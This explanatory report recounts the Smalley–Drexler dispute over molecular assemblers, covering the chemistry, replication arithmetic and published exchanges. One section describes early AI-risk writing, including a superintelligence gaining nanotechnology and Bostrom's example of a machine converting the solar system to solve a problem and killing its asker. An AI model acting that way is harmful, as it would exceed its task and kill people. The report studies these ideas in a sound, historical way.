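# The Smalley–Drexler dispute over molecular assemblers and AI risk writers' reliance on nanotechnology

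## Molecular assemblers and early fears about AI, 1959 to 2001

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed method of manufacturing in which machines no bigger than large molecules build products to atomic precision by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen places. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in a paper and two books between 1981 and 1992. Its best-known device is the molecular assembler. Chemists still use the term in roughly Drexler's sense. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, a 2020 research paper, uses it for a device that steers reactions by holding the reacting molecules precisely in position.

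Between 2001 and 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of hollow carbon molecules, argued in print that molecular assemblers could not work, and Drexler argued back. Most research now called nanotechnology has little to do with their dispute. It concerns materials that have structure on the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and are made by ordinary chemistry and physics.

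The dispute also interests people who worry about artificial intelligence. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, would start out as software and would need some way to act on the physical world before it could endanger anyone. Assemblers were an early and popular proposal for how it might do so. How plausible that proposal is depends on chemistry, so this report covers the chemistry first.

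### Bonds, reactions and catalysts

The atoms in a molecule are held together by bonds. In a covalent bond, the kind that matters most here, two neighbouring atoms share electrons. Separating two bonded carbon atoms takes well over a hundred times the energy that thermal motion typically supplies at room temperature, which is why diamond, where every atom has four such bonds, lasts. Atoms that share no electrons still attract each other weakly through van der Waals forces, which are too weak to notice between everyday objects but strong enough to make molecules stick together.

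In a chemical reaction, some bonds break and others form. The starting and final arrangements of the atoms may both be stable, but the atoms have to pass through a strained arrangement in between, and the energy needed to reach it is a barrier. In a flask, molecules collide at random and react only if they meet at a suitable angle and with enough energy to get over the barrier. Chemists influence this by choosing the ingredients, the solvent, the temperature and the order of the steps, but they do not position individual molecules.

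A catalyst gives a reaction a route with a lower energy barrier and comes out unchanged. Living cells use enzymes as catalysts. Enzymes are proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into compact shapes. An enzyme has a pocket that fits certain molecules. It holds them side by side, strains the bonds that have to break and can keep the surrounding water away from the reaction. The ribosome, a larger machine made of protein and RNA, follows a program, joining amino acids into a chain in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Enzymes and ribosomes both depend on random motion in water to bring them molecules, and they bind the right ones as they arrive rather than reaching out for them.

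### From Feynman's small hands to Drexler's proteins

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology about making things on a very small scale. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) started from the remote-controlled hands that nuclear plants used to handle radioactive material. An operator would use similar controls to drive hands at one-quarter scale. Those hands would build small tools and another set of hands, smaller by a further factor of four, and so on. Six such steps would reduce a lathe to about 1/4000 scale. Each set of hands would also make ten copies of the next, so the number of tiny workshops would grow as their size fell. Feynman calculated that a billion lathes of that size would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

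Feynman foresaw that stickiness would be a problem. At small scales gravity hardly matters and van der Waals attraction matters a great deal, so a nut would not drop off its bolt after someone unscrewed it. He compared this to a man with molasses on his hands trying to get rid of a glass of water. Some forty years later, Smalley made stickiness at the scale of single atoms one of his objections to assemblers.

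The most distant goal in Feynman's programme was to place atoms one by one, "within reason", since nobody can put them into a chemically unstable arrangement. A physicist could then make any substance that a chemist wrote down. Feynman thought this possible in principle, but added that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise everything anyway.

The talk had almost no influence on the scientific literature in its first twenty years, according to a 2008 article by the anthropologist Chris Toumey, who traced its citations. Donald Eigler, in *Feynman's Vision*, dates its fame to the 1990s. Eigler is well placed to judge, since he and a colleague at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms on a surface in 1990 with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that senses and can move single atoms with a very fine needle. By then nanotechnology already had a public following,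 and Feynman's talk gave the field a distinguished origin.

Drexler cited Feynman, but he proposed building up from molecules instead of shrinking larger machines. In *Molecular engineering*, written while he was working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Space Systems Laboratory, Drexler (1981) pointed out that cells already contain machines built to atomic specifications. Engineers could use existing proteins and learn to design new ones, bypassing the barrier that stops conventional miniaturisation.

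The obvious difficulty in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a chain of amino acids would fold. Drexler answered that designing a protein is an engineering problem, separate from the scientific problem of predicting how natural proteins fold. Natural selection favors proteins that fold reliably, whether or not chemists can easily predict the result, but a designer can choose only sequences that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. The argument was good, and later work supported it. In a 1988 note, Drexler could point to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch while the prediction problem was still open. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size.

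Drexler then argued by analogy from proteins to machinery. The bacterial flagellum has a reversible rotary motor, muscle proteins pull, and a single chemical bond can act as a bearing because the parts on either side can turn around it. He reasoned that an engineer with struts, motors and bearings could build a manipulator. Thermal vibration in typical structures is a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so the manipulator could place its tool with atomic precision. This *positional control* would let it select one of many identical bonds in a large molecule by location, whereas a chemist with a flask has to find a way to make that bond react differently from its neighbours.

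Drexler acknowledged that protein machines would be seriously limited by their need for water and moderate temperatures. He proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact, strongly bonded solids. These could work in a vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and could handle fragments so reactive that water would destroy them. He wrote that a critic would have to argue that protein design would remain impossible, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build the next generation. The later dispute centered on the third objection, which Drexler answered least fully in the paper. In the passage that weighs the objections, he gave it a single sentence, which appeals to the general achievements of organic chemistry.

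### The assembler of 1986

*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to general readers and named the second-generation machine the "assembler". In it, Drexler contrasted the "bulk technology" of all earlier history, from flint axes to silicon chips, with a molecular technology that handles atoms individually. He gave the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can seldom replace one particular hydrogen by stirring in an ingredient. A programmable machine would grip the large molecule, bring a small one against the right spot, let the bond form and go on to the next.

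*Mechanosynthesis* is chemical synthesis in which a machine, rather than random collision in a fluid, brings the reactants together. An assembler is a machine that does this under program control. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a long survey by two supporters of the programme, collects the details of Drexler's 1986 design. Drexler pictured something like a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and a set of arms outside. An advanced version might contain a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts, or about a hundred atoms per part.

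Drexler's claim grew between his 1981 paper and his 1986 book. In the paper, he wrote that one might "speculate" that his machines could make most structures of technological interest. In the book, he wrote that assemblers would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern and build almost anything that natural law permits. Both friendly and hostile readers tended to drop the qualifiers "virtually", "stable" and "almost", and the claim that a machine can make anything is much easier to attack than the claim that it can make many things.

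Drexler also answered the objections raised by then. Quantum uncertainty blurs whole atoms far less than electrons, because atoms have heavy nuclei. Heat makes molecules shake, yet the enzymes that copy DNA in some cells make fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because other enzymes proofread the copy. Radiation breaks molecules, but cells replace the broken ones. Evolution never produced an assembler, but it also never produced other machines that work, such as jet engines. Most of these answers rely on the example of living cells, which establishes that molecular machines are possible but does not settle whether a machine could do with diamond in a vacuum what enzymes do with proteins in water.

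He expected the technology within ten to fifty years, that is, between 1996 and 2036.

### Copies of copies

A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. Freitas and Merkle quote a simulation from Drexler's popular writing in which a stiff molecular arm completes about a million operations per second. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, so at one atom per operation the arm would need about 1.6 trillion years to build it, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

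The scheme therefore needs an enormous number of arms, and the cheap way to get them is to have assemblers build assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that copies itself in a thousand seconds. With the number doubling each time, there would be over 68 billion replicators after ten hours, and they would weigh a kilogram after about fifteen and a half. He had noted in passing in the 1981 paper that labour costs could approach zero because automated equipment would also produce more production equipment. Replication is attractive because, once the first replicator works, the cost of almost any product falls towards the cost of raw materials, energy and the design.

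The same doubling frightened people, including Drexler. Replicators would keep multiplying unless they ran short of materials or their design made them stop. In a chapter titled "Engines of Destruction", he described artificial bacteria, tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, that might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario was called grey goo. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to show that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

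Hardly anyone put numbers on the danger for fourteen years. Freitas (2000) made the first attempt in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, and preferred to call the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. His main constraint was heat, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it uses energy that ends up as heat. He estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish, and that faster ones would run hotter and be detectable sooner. That is slower than Drexler's "days", but the estimate depends on the assumption that somebody is watching for replicators and can stop them. Drexler played the scenario down in 2004.

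### Diamondoid and the nanofactory

Drexler made the scientific case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook of more than 500 pages based on a course he taught at Stanford and his doctoral thesis at MIT. It covers the physics of molecular machines, then the design of components such as gears, bearings and mechanical computers, then possible ways to get to such machines from existing chemistry.

Its preferred material is *diamondoid*. To chemists the word means a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons with the same framework as diamond. In Drexler's circle it means any stiff, strongly bonded solid that resembles diamond. Stiffness matters because of heat. Standard statistical physics gives the random displacement σ of a tool held by a spring of stiffness s at temperature T:

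σ² = k_B T / s

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres. The distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres, so the tool wanders by about an eighth of a bond length and will nearly always meet the intended atom. With a floppy arm of 0.1 newtons per metre the figure is 0.2 nanometres, and the tool may well meet the neighbour. This is the quantitative reason for wanting to leave proteins behind.

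Building diamond by mechanosynthesis would work roughly as follows. The surface starts with a hydrogen atom on each exposed carbon, which keeps it from reacting. A tool tip that binds hydrogen strongly pulls the hydrogen off one site, leaving a carbon with an unused bond. Another tip presses a fragment containing one or two carbon atoms against that site until a bond forms, then withdraws. The fragment stays behind only if it is bound more tightly to the surface than to the tip. The tip therefore has to hold the fragment firmly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it, and chemists had never built a set of tools that could do this for diamond.

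A vat of free-floating assemblers is an awkward way to run such a process. *Nanosystems* leans towards fixed machinery, and Drexler's followers came to call the result a *nanofactory*. *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular 1991 book on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes it as an automated factory with belts, rollers and swinging arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. Each machine repeats one job. Small blocks go to larger machines that join them into bigger blocks, an arrangement called *convergent assembly*. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's illustration. If robots assemble a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assemble each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, then ten levels separate the car from molecules. The arithmetic works because a thousand to the tenth power is 10³⁰, more than the number of atoms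 in a car. A nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory, so production capacity could still double repeatedly, but none of its machines would have to survive in the wild or feed on plants.

Chemists were not persuaded. Philip Ball, who reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1993, thought that chemical methods might reach some of Drexler's aims more directly. He was questioning whether anyone would want to use Drexler's approach, a milder complaint than Smalley's would be.

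### Joy's essay and the federal programme

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech, and he requested about $500 million in his budget for the programme, which would coordinate and expand federal research. He quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, and the excitement in his speech came from that older vision. But most of the money was for research that chemists and physicists were already doing on nanoscale materials, electronics, instruments and medicine.

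Three months later, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He recalled that *Engines of Creation* had once made him feel good about nanotechnology. Nanotechnology's dangers had seemed remote until the previous summer, when he learned how far molecular electronics had come. He now expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, and thought people could use them to design both intelligent robots and destructive replicators.

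Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He also thought these technologies were easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, because they might require mainly knowledge rather than rare materials and large installations. He repeated Drexler's grey goo passage and concluded that humanity should give up certain lines of research. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and one of Drexler's closest allies, answered him at a Stanford symposium on 1 April.

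Supporters of the new programme needed Congress to pay for nanotechnology in the same year that a famous engineer told a large public that nanotechnology might consume the living world. If they had replied that assemblers were far off, or that careful design would make them safe, they would have conceded that assemblers were possible. Saying that assemblers were impossible dismissed the fear at once and also separated the laboratories' nanotechnology from Drexler's. Smalley, the programme's most prominent scientific champion, said they were impossible. He and his colleagues had a motive for this position, which some of Drexler's defenders have emphasised, but the motive has no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry.

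### What the early writers on AI wanted nanotechnology for

*Engines of Creation* dealt with AI more than its reputation as the grey goo book suggests. It has a whole chapter on thinking machines, and in the foreword Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of nanoscopic processors working in parallel. Drexler expected assemblers to build the hardware, and estimated that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage could fit in a box a micrometre wide, about the size of a bacterium. Better automated design would also speed the development of assemblers. He discussed the dangers of replicating assemblers and thinking machines together, and worried at least as much about governments as about accidents. A state with both technologies would no longer need its people for labour, he warned, and might discard them.

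Nanotechnology is the central subject of that book. AI is one of the things nanotechnology makes possible and one of the things that speed its development. The two writers who did most to shape later thinking about AI risk gave AI more weight relative to nanotechnology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was a teenager when he put "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996. Its main argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as clever as the researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. The argument does not require an assembler. In his early writing, Yudkowsky expected that such minds would soon have nanotechnology. He also feared that people would fight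 a war with nanotechnological weapons if superintelligence did not come first, which was partly why he was in a hurry to build it around 2000.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for which he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal for giving an AI goals that stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. Most of it is about the structure of goals, and the arguments in those chapters do not depend on assemblers. Nanotechnology has a minor role, as a power that a superintelligence could be expected to acquire and as a rival hazard in the discussion of policy. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for its feasibility and did not argue for it himself.

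The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks", published in 2002, is the most useful of these texts for comparing the risks, because it ranks them. Bostrom listed ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of how probable he thought them, but warned that he meant the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Accidental grey goo came sixth, since engineers could avoid it by not building free-living replicators or by making them depend on a rare chemical.

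In Bostrom's top entry, a malicious person releases bacteria-sized robots built with nanotechnology. He thought such an attack would be easier to develop than a defence against it. In the entry on superintelligence, he described a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. He did not say how the machine would rearrange the planets, only that the danger assumes its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. In 2002, that assumption was not yet backed by a detailed scenario.

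## Smalley's two objections and the first reply, 1997 to 2001

Smalley was friendlier to Drexler's programme a few years before he attacked it. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a Foresight Institute conference on molecular nanotechnology in Palo Alto. He then gave the *Los Angeles Times* an interview, published in Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. With some affection, he called the conference community a fan club, and he thought it was calling on chemists to dream more boldly. The Foresight Institute page *why did smalley change his mind* quotes an earlier text in which he wanted researchers to learn to build atom by atom, as living cells do, and to extend the method to "the dry world".

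Smalley already had names for two problems, though, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A robot that picks up atoms and sticks them together needs fingers smaller than the atoms, and it has to be able to let go. Its fingers are made of atoms too, so they are too fat and too sticky. Smalley added that a new atom disturbs its neighbours. He reckoned 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction and each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control up to 60 separate motions. But he thought a finger with a catalyst or an enzyme at its tip could do the job.

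Smalley located the difficulty more precisely on his Rice University website. He wrote that Drexler's assembler "almost certainly will work" on scales above one nanometre, but that the problem lay within the cubic nanometre around the reaction site. A "completely universal" assembler would have to steer every atom within a few bond lengths of the site, he argued, and there would be no room for the fingers. Leitl (1997), in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, copied the passage to a mailing list.

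Drexler had not quite proposed a universal assembler. Freitas pointed out in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that the term appears only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, and that the same book says assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Drexler did claim that they could build almost anything, so Smalley was criticizing a position close to Drexler's own. But the 1997 objection does not rule out a machine that can carry out only some reactions, and a machine that copies itself needs only the reactions that make its own parts.

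Smalley also doubted that an assembler could be as small as a micrometre across. He told Pescovitz that if each one filled a cubic centimetre and placed one atom at a time, it would take years to make anything. A single arm placing a million atoms per second would in fact need more than five billion years to build a cubic centimetre of diamond, which contains about 1.8 × 10²³ atoms. But a machine that size could have many arms. Bishop (1997), in another post on the same mailing list, argued that absolute size is irrelevant and that the relevant measure is the number of atoms a machine places per second divided by the number it contains. Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands of arms would fit in a cubic micrometre. With a thousand arms per cubic micrometre working at the same rate, a cubic centimetre of machinery could place as many atoms as it contains in about three minutes, provided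 it could get rid of the heat.

By 2000 Smalley was stating his objection without qualification. In a statement for a federal report on the social implications of nanotechnology, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". The Foresight Institute reprinted part of the statement in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He mentioned "fundamental reasons" but gave none there, except to say that the assembly of complex molecules is subtler than the dreamers appreciate. He explained more clearly that the subject bothered him because fear of nanobots might scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler later reminded Smalley of his own earlier rule that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong."

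### The argument of September 2001

*Scientific American* devoted its September 2001 issue to nanotechnology. Drexler argued for his programme in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

Smalley's *fat-fingers objection* starts with how atoms bond. Atoms move so as to lower the energy of their surroundings. The electrons that bond them respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby, and do not belong to one bond alone. An arm that inserts a new atom therefore disturbs the atoms already there. Smalley concluded that the machine has to control those atoms as well, and supposed that it would need an extra arm for each. But the whole region measures about one nanometre on each side, and the arms' fingers, being made of atoms, cannot shrink below a certain size, so they will not all fit.

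The *sticky-fingers objection* is that the atoms in the fingers would cling to the atom they carry, so the machine often could not release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the main passages to a mailing list that August and remarked that they contained nothing really new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms. Finney was right about the premises, but Smalley's conclusion had changed a great deal. In 1997 Smalley had argued that no assembler could carry out every reaction, and now he argued that no assembler could copy itself.

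Smalley's geometry is sound. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that five to 15 atoms take part in an ordinary reaction. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains about 176 atoms. If the workpiece takes up half of that space and five to 15 fingers share the rest, each finger gets about 6 to 18 atoms, which is too few to make it stiff.

Smalley's fingers objection wrongly assumes that every atom needs its own finger to hold it. In the surface of a diamond, strong bonds to neighboring atoms already hold a carbon atom in place. When a tool brings up a new fragment, the surface atoms shift a little and settle into a low-energy arrangement on their own. Chemists working with flasks hold none of their atoms, but they often get the product they want by choosing reactants that settle in the right way.

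A single stiff tool can also prevent most errors of position. Pushing a tool of stiffness s sideways through a distance x takes an energy of ½sx². For a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a displacement of one carbon–carbon bond length takes about 29 times k_B T at room temperature. The chance that thermal motion supplies an energy E falls off roughly as

P ≈ exp(−E / k_B T)

so the tool would stray that far only about once in a few trillion tries, ignoring any pull from the neighbouring atom.

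This calculation covers where the reaction happens but not which reaction it is. A carbon fragment with two unused bonds might attach to one surface atom, bridge two of them, or pull off a hydrogen atom and leave with it. A designer has to find reactants and an angle of approach for which every wrong outcome has a much higher energy barrier than the right one. This is the serious part of Smalley's objection, and it has to be answered separately for each reaction.

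Leitl had seen this in 1997. He described Smalley's point as a control problem, with only coarse control over a few of many moving parts, but he doubted that the energy landscape would be very rugged for a rigidly held, highly reactive tool. His own worries were more practical. He thought an accuracy of 10 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) would be plenty and 100 too poor. Thermal motion displaces the stiff tool described above by about 20 picometres. He also worried that contaminants would collect on the surface and that bulky tools would get in each other's way. He suspected that the worst problem would be building the first assembler without already having one.

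The sticky-fingers objection depends on relative bond strengths. If the surface holds a fragment more tightly than the tip does by 28 times k_B T, the formula above implies that the fragment would stay on the tip about once in a trillion attempts. That difference is about a fifth of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, and chemists know many pairs of bonds that differ by more. The tool's motion can also help. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) includes a calculated example in which the tool twists and pulls away, leaving a single carbon atom behind. Twisting weakens a double bond because part of the bond depends on how the two atoms line up.

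A calculation does not prove that a tool will work, and each new step in building a structure may require another suitable pair of bonds. Still, Smalley's conclusion was stronger than his wording supports. If release is "often" impossible, then it is sometimes possible, and a designer can try to use only the reactions that allow it.

### The production arithmetic

Smalley also explained in the article why anyone would want assemblers to copy themselves. He imagined one that places a billion atoms per second. A mole, the chemist's standard quantity, is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, or 12 grams if they are carbon. One assembler would need about 19 million years to place that many.

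He then supposed that each nanobot consists of a billion atoms, an assumption that Cait Fellows quotes in a student essay on the dispute. Such a nanobot could copy itself in one second. After a minute, 60 doublings would produce 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, nanobots. Together they could place a mole of atoms in about half a millisecond.

Drexler and his colleagues objected that this rate was a thousand times too fast. *Nanosystems* had proposed about a million placements per second. Using the lower rate gives very different times.

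| | A billion atoms per second | A million atoms per second |
|---|---|---|
| One assembler places a mole of atoms | 19 million years | 19 billion years |
| One assembler copies itself | 1 second | 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) |
| 60 doublings | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| The resulting 10¹⁸ assemblers place a mole of atoms | half a millisecond | half a second |

They called Smalley's rate a straw man and wrote that diamondoid machines working that fast would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. Heat would certainly be a problem. If each placement turns a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond into heat, a machine that places its own weight in carbon every second produces about 7 million joules per kilogram each second, enough to warm diamond by several thousand degrees. Friction would add more. At the slower rate, the machine would warm by about 14 degrees per second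 under the same assumption, and a coolant could plausibly carry that heat away.

The correction changes little, because seventeen hours is still a short time to turn one invisible machine into 10¹⁸, which would weigh about 23 kilograms if made of carbon. A thousand seconds per copy is Drexler's own figure from 1986. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he noted that a bacterium in good conditions takes about as long to copy itself. Large animals are a poor guide to what small replicators can do, but *Nature's Way*, a college teaching note, uses them to show how slow biological production is. It calculates that humans, elephants and whales grow by only 5 to 10 per cent of their own volume a year.

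Both calculations assume that every assembler, including the last, has the right molecules, a supply of energy and somewhere to put its waste heat. Neither calculation helps determine whether assemblers are possible. Smalley argues that they are impossible because of what happens at the reaction site, and his argument doesn't depend on how fast the machine places atoms.

### One tip and two reactants

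Drexler and seven co-authors answered later in 2001 with *A Debate About Assemblers*, published through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. Two of the co-authors, Freitas and Merkle, restated the arguments in their 2004 survey.

They first addressed the number of fingers. Many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one and a single tip can bring the other, so the machine needs one finger, rather than the up to 15 that Smalley had counted. Drexler had described his tools this way since at least 1991. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, he compared each tool to a stapler that holds one staple. The tool arrives loaded with a few atoms, attaches them to the workpiece by a chemical reaction, and is then empty. Merkle had also studied reactions that bring together two, three or four reactants on separate tips, so the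 literature did include designs with several fingers, but far fewer than 15.

Smalley's picture of a hand picking up single atoms did have a basis in Drexler's own writing. In 1986 Drexler had written that the arm would move pieces into place "atom by atom (or group by group)", and the first half of that phrase became famous. His later designs avoid the difficulty by carrying small reactive molecules, whose handles can be as wide as the designer likes as long as the reactive end is narrow.

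The reply's best experimental evidence came from Wilson Ho and H. J. Lee. In 1999 they put iron atoms and carbon monoxide molecules on a silver surface cooled to 13 degrees above absolute zero. They used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up one carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two. Then they bonded a second carbon monoxide molecule to the same iron atom. They controlled the pick-up and release by adjusting the voltage and current at the tip.

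That result is a clear counterexample to the strongest reading of both objections. One tip was enough, nobody held the surrounding silver atoms, and the tip released its molecule. But the experiment was far from an assembler. Carbon monoxide is a sturdy molecule whose internal bond stayed intact throughout, the deep cold kept everything else on the surface from moving, and the product was a single small molecule. Building diamond would require a long sequence of steps, each adding a fragment to the last result, and a designer can learn little about how carbon fragments will behave from a reaction that works on iron. Experimenters have since gone further with other tips and surfaces.

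Drexler's side also had a fallback in case tips turned out to be too clumsy for single atoms and small molecules. Ordinary chemistry could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and a machine could then join them. Freitas and Merkle point out that "atomically precise" describes the finished product, which can be made without handling atoms individually. They conclude that the fat-fingers problem "disappears".

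This goes too far. A larger block is easier to grip and aim, and chemists can choose its reactive ends in advance. But the bond that joins two blocks still forms in a region about a nanometre across, and the atoms there have to end up in the right arrangement. Blocks also restrict what the machine can make, because every product has to be divisible into pieces that chemists can make in bulk and that join reliably. That restriction would be acceptable for many purposes, but such a machine could do less than the one described in *Engines of Creation*.

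Their most general argument was that the failure of some reactions does not rule out many others that work. Freitas and Merkle add that one feasible design is enough to prove feasibility, whereas Smalley had to exclude every possible design, including those nobody had thought of. This is correct, and Smalley had not come close to excluding them all. But nobody on Drexler's side had a working design to exhibit. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge the lack of working assemblers and compare it to the lack of moon rockets in 1950. They also use a loose historical analogy, based on the 45 years between the first hand-operated and the first automatic large-scale replicators, to suggest that an assembler or nanofactory would arrive between 2015 and 2019, but nobody built a nanofactory in those years.

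The logical point is also weaker for a general-purpose machine. One workable set of reactions for hydrocarbons would refute Smalley, but it would not bring machines that also build with steel, copper and silicon. The physicist Philip Moriarty, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, thought Drexler had chosen the system in *Nanosystems* carefully, with the surface science in mind, but could not see why anyone would extend the scheme to almost every element in the periodic table.

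### What the ribosome proves

The most effective part of the reply was the example of the ribosome, which every chemist accepts. Ribosomes produce proteins with every atom in its intended place in the chain. Drexler and his co-authors argued that if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems, ribosomes would have them too.

The way a ribosome works supports this. Each amino acid arrives attached to a carrier molecule, whose other end matches a short stretch of the RNA program. The ribosome holds the new carrier next to the one that holds the growing chain. The chain then leaves its old carrier and bonds to the new amino acid in a single reaction. The ribosome does not grip each atom individually, and it needs no separate step to release the chain from the old carrier, because the old bond breaks as the new one forms.

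The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow a program, hold two reactants in position and make long molecules with very few errors. Smalley could not consistently accept this and claim that his two problems rule out such machines in general. He had effectively said the same in 1997, when he put an enzyme on the fingertip.

The ribosome proves much less about diamondoid. It makes the same kind of bond every time, always at the end of the chain. It never has to select one of many identical sites on a large surface, as Drexler wanted positional control to do. It also fixes only the order of the amino acids, and the chain then folds into its three-dimensional shape as it jostles about in water. Diamond cannot fold into shape after assembly, so a machine would have to place each atom in a rigid lattice, where the atom would end up with as many as four strong bonds.

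Ribosomes also differ from the proposed assemblers in the accuracy they need. By the usual estimates, a ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid about once in every few thousand. Cells cope by destroying faulty proteins and making more. An assembler built with a billion placements at the same error rate would contain hundreds of thousands of mistakes. The calculation of thermal motion suggests that a stiff tool in a vacuum might do far better, but that claim rests on the calculation rather than on the ribosome. Two years later, Smalley made the water surrounding the ribosome central to his argument.

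Other scientists noticed the same gap. In the published record of a University of Nottingham debate, with Moriarty as corresponding author, one speaker accepted that living things are full of sophisticated nanoscale machines and credited Drexler as the first to argue from them, but asked whether they prove Drexler's own version feasible. The physicist Richard Jones observes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, that cells use design principles quite different from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. Engineers might copy those principles in synthetic materials and produce a powerful nanotechnology with few gears or rigid arms.

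George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made a related case in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Smalley. *The Evolution of Nanomachinery* (csy, 2001), a Slashdot summary of his article, reports that Whitesides doubted Drexler's mechanical assemblers and thought biology and chemistry were better guides to nanomachines than mechanical engineering. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing posted a separate reply to him, again defending the feasibility of nonbiological assemblers, according to the Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*. Whitesides could be right about the best route even if such assemblers are feasible. In 1981 Drexler himself had proposed starting with proteins, so the two disagreed largely about whether engineers could later do without biology.

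## The 2003 exchange on enzymes, water and dry chemistry

Smalley kept repeating his fat-fingers and sticky-fingers objections after Drexler and his colleagues had replied to them. On 16 April 2003 Drexler published an open letter to Smalley, which he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He called the tiny hands in Smalley's 2001 article "Smalley fingers" and said they were not part of his proposal. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need such fingers, and that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never handling single atoms. That claim fits his technical work better than it fits the wording of his 1986 book.

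Smalley promised an answer within a few weeks. When none had come after more than two months, Drexler (2003), in *Toward closure*, compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". In March 2003 he told the President's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time, with molecular perfection. Drexler took this as a retraction and asked Smalley to confirm it.

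The statements conflict less than they seem to, because "one atom at a time" can describe either a product in which every atom has a planned place or a process in which a machine handles every atom separately. Chemists and cells make such products without handling each atom separately. Drexler relied on the same distinction when he defended "atom-by-atom control" in July, after denying in April that his machines would manipulate individual atoms. Both men wanted atomically precise products but disagreed about what kind of machine could make them.

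### Smalley's argument from water

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter on 1 December, along with Smalley's reply, Drexler's answer and a final letter from Smalley. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley began his reply by apologising for any offence and wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. The science writer Ed Regis reports that Smalley used to call himself a fan of Drexler and gave Drexler's books to decision-makers at Rice University.

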